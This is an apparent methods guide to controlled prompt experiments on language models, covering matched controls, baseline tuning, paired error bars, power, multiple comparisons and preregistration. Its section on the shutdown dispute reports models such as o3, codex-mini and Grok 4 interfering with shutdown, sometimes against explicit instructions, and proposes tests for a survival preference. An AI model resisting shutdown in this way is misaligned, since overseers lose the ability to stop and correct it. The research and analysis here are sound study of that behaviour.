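| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |

Both harnesses ran the same model, so better training cannot explain the difference. More computation is also an unlikely explanation, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every reasoning setting and used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the combinations of game and setting that both harnesses solved. The difference can therefore be attributed to how the harness managed context. The size of the difference varied greatly with reasoning effort, however, so no single number describes how much context management added.

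The comparison also does not show which part of context management mattered. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of deleting old messages. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI attributes improvements to both changes but publishes no score for either alone.

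A factorial design would add the two missing arms, one that keeps the reasoning but deletes old messages and one that discards the reasoning but condenses the history. If keeping the reasoning accounted for the gain, the experimenter could test whether its content mattered by supplying reasoning of equal length from a different game. Outside researchers may not be able to run this control on GPT-6 Astra, because they cannot see the reasoning that the harness preserves.

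## Controlling for a clearer or more helpful prompt

Placebo text can match a treatment's length, position and topic but still lack the practical help that the treatment's wording gives the model. In the invented example, the care prompt gives one kind of help by asking for accuracy, without mentioning the night staff. The table lists six kinds of help, each with a sentence that a less careful researcher might have put only in the people paragraph.

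| Kind of help | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| States the task better | "Report how many of the twelve files you converted." | The same requirements in both prompts |
| Settles a conflict between instructions | "An accurate report matters more than a finished job." | The same priority in both prompts, plus runs without the conflict |
| Names a strategy | "Open every converted file before you write." | The same strategy in both prompts |
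| Hints at the wanted answer | "Some of these files may be damaged." | The same hint in both prompts, plus an arm that hints at the opposite |
| Permits a response | "You may report that the task is incomplete." | The same permission in both prompts, plus runs in which that response would be wrong |
| Fixes the format | "List each file as converted or not converted." | The same template in every arm |

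Copying the sentence into the baseline is enough to test whether the night staff add anything. The researcher should also keep the original baseline, because the difference between the two baselines measures the effect of the extra help.

Experiments that test permissions or hints need an additional arm because these prompts can change a model's answers whether or not the new answers are true. An agent with permission to report failure may start reporting it even when it has succeeded. If all twelve files are sound in some of the runs, the researcher can count false reports of failure as well as false claims of success. Prompts that make models report introspection more often have the same problem.

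### Feedback that belonged in the first prompt

An early example concerns self-correction, in which a model criticises its own answer and then revises it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, re-examined a task in which a model had to write a text using a long list of concepts. In an earlier study, the first drafts left out many concepts, and rounds of feedback and revision brought in more of them. But the first prompt had not made clear that the text should include every concept, while the feedback pointed out the missing ones.

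Huang and colleagues moved this requirement into the first prompt. A single draft then covered more of the concepts than the earlier procedure did after all its revisions, and self-correction did not improve it. Much of the original gain could therefore have come from telling the model what the task was.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed later work in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and listed weak first prompts among the unfair comparisons that make self-correction look better than it is. They found little evidence that self-correction works through prompting alone, except on tasks that suit it unusually well. Self-correction does work when the model gets reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or when developers train the model extensively to correct itself. The title of the 2023 paper is therefore a poor guide to current reasoning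 models, many of which learn in training to check their work.

### The dispute over shutdown

The dispute about whether language models resist shutdown centres on a conflict between instructions. In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer would shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and finished the problems. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 initial runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes interfered even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed that instruction every time.

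Critics pointed out that the models could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Palisade responded with prompts that made it clearer which instruction took priority. Resistance fell but did not disappear, and one model, codex-mini, still interfered in 47 per cent of runs when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished. Palisade inferred that some models disobey clear instructions. It did not claim to know why, but suggested that the models might be trying to complete the task, might prefer to survive, or might be imitating characters from their training data.

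Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They counted any response other than going straight ahead with the shutdown as a failure to comply.

| What the prompt told the model | Immediate compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7 |
| To allow a shutdown | 84 |
| That allowing it took priority, and how to do so | 100 |
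| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100 |
| Nothing in advance, with a shutdown request only after the task | 100 |

In the first row, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs. The other 93 per cent were not necessarily all sabotage of the shutdown, because trying to submit its answers early also counted as non-compliance. In the last three conditions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, made no attempt to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs each.

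The DeepMind researchers concluded that unclear instructions and a conflict between goals were enough to explain the behaviour. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but argued that this environment could not provide good evidence of one. Gemini's possible misreading of the shutdown message may also complicate the results. In 89 per cent of the cases where the prompt had told it to allow a shutdown and it did not immediately comply, its written reasoning questioned whether the message was part of the puzzle.

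The clarified prompt both settled the conflict and explained what compliance involved. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, attributes the result to the explanation of how to comply, while the DeepMind researchers emphasise the order of priority. No arm tested the two separately. The researchers added the notice about a newer model to raise the stakes for a model that might want to survive, but Thorstad treats it as a reason for the shutdown, which could make the request easier to accept.

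Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covered thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Resistance depended on how strong and clear the instruction not to interfere with shutdown was, and on where it appeared. Models were consistently less likely to obey it in the system prompt than in the user's message, which surprised the researchers. In the most extreme case, a model interfered in 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

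Thorstad gives figures from this study for the three models that resisted most. Without an instruction to comply, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction in the user's message reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Clarifying that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave the shutdown priority over every other instruction.

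These results are compatible with the DeepMind explanation for o3 and GPT-5. They are harder to reconcile with it for Grok 4, whose behaviour hardly changed even after the clarification settled the obvious conflict. The strongest wording may have worked by adding emphasis, although it also removed any remaining doubt about which instruction took priority. Thorstad adds that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from one model on one harmless task, which he considers weak evidence about shutdown in a catastrophe.

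A small replication published by BlueDot also suggests that the exact wording matters. o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs when given Palisade's instruction to allow it even if the task was incomplete. It had not resisted at all with DeepMind's wording, although the two environments were not identical.

### Does obeying a clear order show that the earlier one was unclear?

Several commenters objected that a model's obeying a clarified prompt does not show that the original prompt was ambiguous. An employee who ignores a polite request to go home at five but obeys a direct order may have understood the request well. Likewise, a model could recognise that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task and count this as a reason to resist, but still obey an explicit order because it gives the order more weight.

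One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the experiment did not exclude such reasoning. In his view, a goal that a user sets and can override in the prompt is much less worrying than one that a model carries between contexts. His critics answered that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so a model could arrive at the same behaviour separately in each new task. This part of the disagreement is about which behaviour is dangerous, and more runs of the same experiment would not settle it.

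Another commenter suggested that the models behaved as if they were still in training, where an automatic grader rewards completed tasks. He rewrote the prompt so that models earned the points by allowing the shutdown. He found one case of resistance in 400 runs across three OpenAI models, one of them at two reasoning settings. This result fits his explanation, but his prompt also made the instructions clearer, so we would expect the same result if ambiguous instructions had caused the resistance.

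A better test would use a four-arm factorial design to vary separately whether stopping leaves the task unfinished and whether it ends the model's own run. The order to stop would have the same wording and position in every arm. Two of the four arms would be the most informative.

| Explanation | The task stops but the model keeps running | The task is finished and the model shuts down |
|---|---|---|
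| The model does not know which instruction has priority | Resistance | Compliance |
| The model gives finishing the task more weight than the order | Resistance | Compliance |
| The model prefers to keep running | Compliance | Resistance |

DeepMind's final condition corresponds to the right-hand column. The three models complied fully, which is good evidence that they had no preference for survival strong enough to override a simple request. DeepMind did not test the left-hand column, where, for example, the set of problems would close early and the model would go on to other work.

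The first two explanations predict the same results in this table, so separating them requires another measurement. In separate runs with the same prompt, the researcher could ask the model, before any shutdown message appears, which instruction has priority. If the model reliably answers that the shutdown instruction does, but still resists in the main runs, it has understood the priority and ambiguity is a poor explanation. If it resists only with prompts for which its answers are wrong or inconsistent, ambiguity becomes more likely. Palisade asked its models afterwards, and some repeated the instruction correctly and then reported that they had done the opposite. This suggests that they had understood it, but a model's later account of its own behaviour is unreliable.

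To detect a mild preference for survival, the researcher also needs a prompt that the model obeys only some of the time. Palisade found that all the models it tested resisted more often when told they would never run again. DeepMind's notice that the model would be replaced had no effect, but the clarified prompt had already produced complete compliance, which may have hidden a small preference, so the two findings are compatible. Palisade's warning also made the scene more dramatic and perhaps more obviously fictional. A matched control would warn of an equally final loss of something else, such as the only copy of a set of records.

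Swapping the model's role is another way to test whether unclear wording explains a result. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions a study that used role-swapped decisions about replacing software. If a model opposes a replacement in the role of the existing system but favours the same replacement in the role of the new one, unclear wording is an unlikely cause, because both versions can be equally clear. In the steering study itself, a small model chose between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper cautions that choosing "keep" does not establish a motive for self-preservation.

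### Keeping the request but removing the guidance

When a prompt names a strategy, a useful control removes that specific advice but still asks the model to do the task carefully. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, which tests whether models see connections that the evidence does not support. In one scenario, a boss and a colleague exchange an unusual number of emails shortly before the reader does not get a promotion. The model rates how likely it is that the colleague was involved, from 1 to 7, where 4 means "uncertain".

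The researchers added a reminder to consider other explanations, weigh the evidence and acknowledge uncertainty. Average ratings over this and a second scenario fell from 5.94 to 4.90 for a Llama model, from 5.12 to 3.80 for Gemma and from 4.14 to 3.44 for a distilled DeepSeek model. In another task, the models chose between two groups of animals with equal proportions of good and bad behaviour but different numbers of reports. For this task, the researchers told the models to compare only the proportions and gave a worked example in which these were equal. This came close to supplying the answer, so the models may just have followed the advice.

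As a control, Mai and colleagues wrote a placeholder reminder of about the same length. For the promotion scenario, it was an instruction to read carefully, follow the rating scale and justify the rating. They report how it affected features inside the models, which they identified with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. Both reminders changed features connected with instructions and sentence structure, but only the specific one substantially increased those connected with analysis and causal reasoning.

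Prompt length or a general request for care is therefore unlikely to explain the change in those features. However, the researchers averaged each feature's activity over the tokens of the prompt, so the result does not show that the model reasoned differently. The specific reminder's phrases about weighing evidence and alternative explanations could by themselves raise the average for features that respond to such language. Measuring only the tokens of the model's answer would reduce this problem. Mai and colleagues also report no ratings or choices under the placeholder, so their experiment does not show how much of the change in behaviour a generic reminder would have produced.

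*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* does report behaviour under its generic controls. For each of 807 test pairs, models had to identify which of two Reddit replies had changed the original poster's mind. In the treatment, the model analysed each reply six times, looking for a different persuasion strategy each time, and averaged the six scores. In the long generic control, the model also produced six analyses and six scores, but was asked only about argument and structure. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

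| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short generic analysis | 53.5 | 61.2 | 60.0 | 60.1 |
| The same, with a request to think step by step | 58.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 60.7 |
| Long generic analysis, six versions | 57.5 | 57.6 | 60.6 | 58.4 |
| Analysis of six persuasion strategies | 60.7 | 62.8 | 60.7 | 61.8 |

The strategy prompts beat the long generic ones on every model, but on Gemini 1.5 by only one pair of replies. Their 5.2-point lead on Gemma is partly due to a poor control, because the long generic prompts scored 3.6 points lower than the short one. The strategy prompts scored between 0.1 and 2.6 points higher than the best of the three generic prompts for each model. With 807 pairs, the standard error of each score is about 1.7 points, so some of these leads could easily be due to chance.

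Another possible explanation, which the long prompts did not control for, is that the scores being averaged were more varied. Six questions about different strategies probably produce more varied scores than six paraphrases of one question, and averaging varied scores can help even if the strategies are irrelevant. Six questions about different features of the text that have no obvious link to persuasion, such as sentence length or use of examples, would test this.

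### Why the baseline needs as much tuning

In the persuasion study, the researchers tried several wordings of the strategy prompts and used the one with the highest validation accuracy for each model. For the long generic control, they instead averaged the scores from all six versions. This gave the strategy prompts an advantage unrelated to the strategies, because the researchers had chosen their wording to suit each model.

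The size of this advantage depends on how much wording matters. Suppose that ten treatment prompts and one baseline prompt come from groups with the same average accuracy, and that wording makes accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If accuracy is normally distributed, the best of the ten will on average exceed the group's mean by

1.54 × 2 = 3.1 points

If the researcher compares that best prompt with the single baseline prompt, the treatment will appear to add about 3 points even though its special feature adds nothing. Testing on new questions removes any part of the lead that came from luck on the validation questions, but not the part that came from better wording. Wording can also have a much larger effect than in this calculation, as it did in Wei and colleagues' coin-flip task.

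A fair comparison gives the treatment and baseline prompts the same number of candidate wordings, the same validation questions and the same rule for choosing a winner. If the researcher selects a treatment prompt separately for each model, they should do the same for the baseline. Equal effort should go into writing the candidates for both, whether people or programs write them, and into any search over harness settings. Baseline candidates must not contain the feature under study. For example, if that feature is a mention of a reader, a search for the care prompt that yields the fewest false claims could easily produce one that includes it.

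Tuning includes anything else the researcher fits to the data. The persuasion study also asked models to predict how much people would donate to charity after a conversation. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 152 with a basic prompt, 102 with a refined version of that prompt, and 4.6 with the strategy method. Refining the baseline prompt therefore removed about a third of the strategy method's apparent advantage. The strategy method also included a small neural network trained on earlier conversations, which could learn the usual size of a donation. A baseline with the same network, trained on scores from a generic prompt, would show how much the strategies contributed.

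Unequal tuning can also distort attempts to make a behaviour disappear. The DeepMind researchers revised their shutdown instructions after reading Gemini's responses, then tested them on o3 and o4-mini to check that they had not fitted the wording to only one model. Palisade's follow-up experiments included several small changes that increased resistance, the largest of which was moving the instruction to the system prompt. A researcher who tries enough wordings may find one that nearly eliminates a behaviour and another that makes it common. Running both groups' prompts in both environments, with the same models and measure of resistance, would show how much of the disagreement comes from wording. The DeepMind researchers ran part of this comparison and found that Palisade's clarified prompts were less effective than their own in the DeepMind environment.

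## Choosing the sample size and the decision rule

Two arms rarely give the same result, even when their prompts are equally well chosen, because a model's answers vary from run to run and some tasks happen to suit one prompt better. Researchers therefore need to decide before running the experiment how many tasks to use and what result would support the claim.

Suppose that the researcher in the invented example writes 400 scenarios, which are versions of the file-conversion task with different files and different damage. The agent attempts each scenario once with each prompt. It falsely claims to have finished in 120 scenarios with the plain prompt, 84 with the care prompt and 72 with the people prompt. The total reduction, in percentage points, divides as follows:

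12 = 3 + 9

The care prompt, the matched control, produces 9 of the 12 points, so the claim about the night staff depends on the 3-point difference between the care prompt and the people prompt.

### Comparing the arms scenario by scenario

The agent attempted the same scenarios with all three prompts, so the researcher can compare any two prompts within each scenario. Only the discordant scenarios, in which the agent makes a false claim with one prompt but not the other, provide evidence of a difference between the two.

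| Prompts compared | False claim only with the first | False claim only with the second | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and people | 80 | 32 | 12 | 7 to 17 |
| Plain and care | 74 | 38 | 9 | 4 to 14 |
| Care and people | 40 | 28 | 3 | −1 to 7 |

If *b* and *c* are the two counts of discordant scenarios and *n* is the number of all scenarios, then

difference = (b − c) / n

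standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if the researcher repeated the experiment with new scenarios of the same kind. For the care and people prompts, it is √(68 − 12²/400) / 400, or 2.06 points. For yes-or-no outcomes, this formula is almost identical to the one for the paired standard error that Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model evaluations. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the difference.

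Treating the arms as separate groups of scenarios, rather than as pairs, would give a standard error of 2.80 points. Reducing that to 2.06 without pairing would take about 85 per cent more scenarios. Pairing helps because a scenario that leads the agent to make a false claim with one prompt often does so with the other.

Pairing can help more when researchers also average several answers to each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing alone reduces this to about 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

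### Why two tests against the baseline are not enough

Researchers often test the treatment and the control separately against the baseline and then compare the verdicts, which can be misleading. Suppose the invented experiment had only 100 scenarios but the same proportions, making the intervals twice as wide. The people prompt's 12-point reduction would have an interval of about 2 to 22, which excludes zero, while the care prompt's 9-point reduction would have an interval of about −1 to 19, which does not. Comparing those verdicts would suggest that mentioning people works and asking for accuracy does not, even though the two prompts would differ by only 3 points, with an interval of about −5 to 11, which includes zero.

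*The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) describes this mistake, which can happen even when the two results look far apart. A later post by Gelman, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), considers two identical experiments, one with p = 0.005 and the other with p = 0.2. Their estimates are 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero. The difference between them is 1.53, with a standard error of √2, or about 1.41, so it could easily be due to chance.

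With 400 scenarios, both added paragraphs clearly beat the plain prompt, but this does not show that they work equally well.

### What counts as one observation

The researcher could run each scenario ten times and collect 4,000 reports per arm, but reports from the same scenario might not be independent. In the extreme case, the agent behaves the same way every time it meets a given scenario, and the nine extra runs add no information. Treating all the reports as independent would still divide the calculated standard error by √10, from 2.06 to 0.65 points. The interval for the 3-point difference would shrink to between 1.7 and 4.3, and an inconclusive result would look like strong evidence.

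The unit of analysis should therefore be the scenario. If the agent attempts each scenario several times, the researcher should average the results for each scenario within each arm, take the difference between the two averages, and calculate the standard error from the 400 differences.

Repeated runs still reduce the part of the error that comes from the agent's inconsistency. In an illustration by Miller, the chance of a correct answer ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Answering each question twice then reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and answering it four times reduces it by half. More repetitions can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

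The sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Setting it to zero does not solve this problem, and Miller advises against doing so unless the experiment is about that setting. At zero, a scenario that used to produce a false claim in 60 per cent of runs may produce one every time, so the agent looks more consistent but the scenarios differ more from one another. The average rate of false claims can also shift.

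The choice of scenarios should count as a source of error when the claim extends beyond the scenarios tested. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which needs wider uncertainty intervals. A claim about how agents behave when people rely on them is about a wider population of scenarios than the 400 tested, even if the researcher wrote all 400.

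The scenarios may not be independent either. Suppose that the researcher made them from 40 templates, with ten scenarios each, and that differences between the arms have a correlation of 0.1 within a template. The variance grows by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

The standard error rises from 2.06 to 2.83 points, as if there were only about 210 scenarios. Miller found larger corrections in real tests. Allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on a mathematics test with each problem translated into several languages.

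The usual remedy is to resample or reshuffle whole groups of related items. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how models revise beliefs about characters in stories, has 2,415 items but only 221 stories, so the researchers resampled stories to calculate their intervals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. For the same reason, Farmanfarmaian based the main tests in the study of earlier solutions on 60 problems rather than on the 472 sets of solutions the model had seen.

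### Several wordings for each arm

Adding scenarios does not help if the difference between the arms comes from one unusual sentence. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that the variance from prompt wording shrinks only with the number of wordings. The error is easy to miss because a confidence interval that ignores wording narrows as test items are added, even though the estimate may still be wrong.

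The researcher could write ten pairs of paragraphs, each matched except for the mention of people, and use each pair in 40 scenarios. This would require no extra runs. Suppose that the true effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the rest of the standard error is 2.06. Then the total is

one pair: √(2.06² + 2²/1) = 2.87

ten pairs: √(2.06² + 2²/10) = 2.15

With one pair, the standard error could never fall below 2 points, no matter how many scenarios the researcher added. The researcher should also report the difference for each pair, because an effect that appears with only two of ten wordings does not support a general claim about people.

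Wording matters more in some experiments than in others. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the format of the prompt given to a judge, a model that grades another model's output, moved its scores by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and graded model, while changing the temperature moved them by at most 0.6 points. After testing a second pairing, *AgentJudgeBench* concluded that the size of the format effect depended on the pairing, as did its direction on hard queries. In Messing's data, wording had little effect. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four wordings, and wording contributed less than 0.5 per cent of the variance on a safety benchmark.

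The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance on that safety benchmark. If a model decides whether the agent's reports contain false claims, the researcher should use the same judges for every arm. A judge that is too strict with all reports may barely distort a comparison, but one that is more lenient towards reports that mention the night staff could create the whole effect. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies wording, judges and other settings together, to find out which need the most repetition.

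### When a difference is small enough to ignore

The interval of −1 to 7 points for the care and people prompts includes zero, so the experiment has not established a content effect. To find out whether any effect is negligible, the researcher needs an equivalence test, with the margin set at the smallest difference that would matter.

Suppose that the researcher decided beforehand that a difference of less than 5 points would be too small to matter. The test asks whether the data rule out a difference of +5 or more and also one of −5 or less, each at the 5 per cent level. This amounts to checking whether the 90 per cent interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. Here it is

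3 ± 1.645 × 2.06 = −0.4 to 6.4

The interval extends beyond +5, so the equivalence test fails too. The data therefore don't establish whether there is a content effect. Deciding in advance how to interpret each combination of test results makes it harder to present an inconclusive result as a success or a refutation.

| 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above zero | Extends beyond the margin | A content effect, possibly large enough to matter |
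| Entirely above zero | Inside the margin | A content effect too small to matter |
| Includes zero | Inside the margin | No content effect large enough to matter |
| Includes zero | Extends beyond the margin | Undecided |

The margin needs a practical reason, such as how many extra false reports the night staff could catch. The same data would have passed the equivalence test with a margin of 7 points, so a researcher who set the margin after seeing the interval could decide whether the test passed.

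Farmanfarmaian met the same difficulty when he changed the layout of a prompt for a follow-up experiment. He had set a margin of 5 points for treating the two layouts as equivalent. The new layout scored 2.3 points higher, but the 95 per cent interval, from −1.8 to +6.8, extended beyond the margin. He therefore did not claim equivalence and limited the follow-up's conclusions to the new layout.

Researchers can also check their analysis by running it on a comparison with no true difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with two samples from the same model. In the invented example, the agent could attempt all the scenarios twice with the care prompt, and the researcher could analyse the two sets of results as if they came from different arms. A clear difference would suggest a fault in the analysis or a change in the model between the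 runs.

### How many scenarios are enough

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For yes-or-no outcomes in pairs, the number of scenarios needed for 80 per cent power in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / δ²

*D* is the share of scenarios that are discordant, and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting. In the example, 68 of the 400 scenarios are discordant, so *D* is 0.17. To detect 3 points, the researcher needs

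n = 7.84 × 0.17 / 0.03² ≈ 1,480

With 400 scenarios, the experiment had only about a 31 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 3 points. It could reliably detect only effects of about 5.8 points or more. A significant result would also have exaggerated a true 3-point effect, because the estimate had to exceed 4 points to be significant.

The researcher should estimate *D* from a pilot but choose *δ* by deciding what size of effect would matter. The observed difference of 3 points is a poor guide, since the true value could plausibly be zero or 6. Halving *δ* quadruples the number of scenarios needed. In a worked example by Miller, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, though the example assumes a different kind of score and no run-to-run variation.

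Running each scenario several times can reduce the number of scenarios needed. If half the variance of the differences came from the agent behaving inconsistently across runs of the same scenario, four runs of each scenario in each arm would reduce the requirement from 1,480 scenarios to about 920. But this would take nearly 3,700 runs per arm instead of 1,480, so it is worthwhile only when new scenarios are hard to write.

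To show equivalence within a 5-point margin at the same rate of discordance, the researcher would need about 580 scenarios for an 80 per cent chance of success if the true effect were zero, but about 2,600 if it were 3 points. An effect can also pass both the test for a difference and the test for equivalence. If 1,480 scenarios again gave a difference of 3 points, the 95 per cent interval would be about 0.9 to 5.1, which excludes zero, and the 90 per cent interval would be about 1.2 to 4.8, which is within the margin. Mentioning people would then have a real effect, but one smaller than the researcher's threshold for mattering.

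### Several comparisons

A test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive when there is no effect. With three independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 per cent. Researchers who would report any of several comparisons as a success therefore need a stricter threshold for each one.

Holm's method, a common correction for multiple tests, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match. Farmanfarmaian used it for three comparisons between reading earlier solutions and making a fresh attempt.

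| Correct solutions in the set | Original p | Multiplied by | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 0.0044 | 3 | 0.0133 |
| None | 0.0118 | 2 | 0.0236 |
| Exactly one | 0.0755 | 1 | 0.0755 |

These p-values come from paired sign tests, which count the problems on which each arm scored higher and ignore ties. For example, when voting scored higher than reading the solutions on 10 problems and lower on 4, the test gave p = 0.18. A sign test also ignores the size of each difference, which helps to explain why the comparison for sets with exactly one correct solution was inconclusive despite an average gain of 24 points. Ignoring ties can also leave little data. The arms' scores differed on only about 20 of the 55 problems with sets of four wrong solutions.

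The two-gate rule needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the treatment has to pass both gates. But if it has an 80 per cent chance of passing each gate, its chance of passing both could be as low as 60 per cent. A researcher who names one comparison in advance as the test of the claim does not need to correct that comparison either.

When an experiment has many arms, researchers can analyse all the results together instead of running a separate calculation for each pair. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered methods in this way and applies them to six models. The 15 possible pairs still need a correction for multiple comparisons, and no correction can account for comparisons that a researcher tried but did not disclose.

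### Adding data after seeing a result

A researcher who finds an inconclusive 3-point difference in 400 scenarios may want to run another 1,080 and test again on all 1,480. If both tests use the 5 per cent level, the overall risk of a false positive exceeds 5 per cent, because either test could produce a significant result by chance. The risk is about 8 per cent with two equally spaced tests and about 14 per cent with five.

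The researcher could divide the permitted error between the two tests, using a threshold of 2.5 per cent for each, so that the total risk of a false positive cannot exceed 5 per cent. The stricter final threshold raises the number of scenarios needed to detect a 3-point difference from 1,480 to about 1,800. Alternatively, the researcher could treat the first 400 scenarios as a pilot and test the claim only on new ones. This needs no correction for the earlier look, but it discards the information from the pilot.

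Farmanfarmaian, for example, collected his data in two batches, starting with 30 problems from one mathematics competition. Before collecting the second batch, he set a rule that he would add problems from another competition if the p-value for sets of four wrong solutions fell between 0.05 and 0.15. The p-value was 0.109, so he added 30 more problems and tested the combined results.

After collecting the data, he developed a correction for this procedure. It allowed an error rate of 0.025 for a finding from the first competition alone and another 0.025 for the three combined comparisons. The result for four wrong solutions passed narrowly, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0236.

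That narrow pass deserves some caution because he devised the correction after seeing the data, but the same two comparisons also passed under his original analysis. The original procedure produced a false finding in only 2.7 per cent of simulations with no true effects. The rate is probably this low because an exact sign test is strict when few problems are untied. The split provides a firmer guarantee because it limits the risk of any false finding even when some of the effects are real.

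### Current guidance on error bars

Official guidance now recommends several of these practices. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to choose the number of test items with a power analysis where possible, run several trials per item, and report standard errors or intervals. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance builds on a draft from NIST, which asked for public comments until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

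The Network also advises evaluators to adjust prompts on one set of items and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation, though it adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the split. With 400 scenarios, this would leave only 80 to 120 for the final test, far too few to detect a 3-point effect. The 1,480 scenarios in the power calculation must exclude any that the researcher used to choose the prompts.

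The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as making false claims, and it does not cover how to interpret results. The same calculations apply to behavioural experiments, and researchers do not have to write the code themselves. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing language model evaluations and notes that every statistical routine in it is decades old.

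## Registering predictions before the run

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if researchers disclose every comparison they made. In experiments on language models, they can easily make many more comparisons than they report, because another run may take seconds and cost a few cents. The main safeguard is preregistration, a dated commitment to predictions, methods and analysis made before collecting the data.

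Suppose that mentioning people has no effect in the invented example, and that the researcher tries 20 wordings of the people paragraph. Each two-sided test at the 5 per cent level has a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a significant fall in false claims. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one wording seems to work is

1 − 0.975²⁰ = 0.40

A reader who sees only the successful wording has no way of knowing about the other 19.

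### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much such choices can matter. The simulation tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let a number seen earlier pull a later estimate towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers:

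9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430

An index measured how far the anchor pulled the estimates in each version. Zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from negative values, which suggest the reverse of anchoring, to more than 1. A researcher could therefore report strong anchoring, none or the opposite. They could also pick three models from different families that happened to agree and present the selection as a robustness check.

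The simulation does not show whether language models are prone to anchoring, and Vaccaro does not claim it does. Some of the spread may be real, since a model may anchor on one question and not on another, and chance alone would put some distance between the highest and lowest of 2,430 estimates. But each version was a defensible experiment, so the choice of version could decide the conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found a similar problem in studies that use models to label texts. Even when using only the best-performing models, a researcher could often find a reasonable setup that led to a false conclusion.

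Vaccaro argues that experiments with AI agents are cheap to run and involve many design choices. Experiments on people also involve many choices, but recruiting participants is expensive enough to limit how many of them researchers can try. Benchmark runs are cheap, but their questions and scores are usually fixed.

Some economists instead see little benefit in registering an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, because anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Rerunning it can address doubts about the final version of the experiment, but published code does not show how many versions came before. Critics would have to explore the alternatives themselves, while the original researcher already knows which ones were tried.

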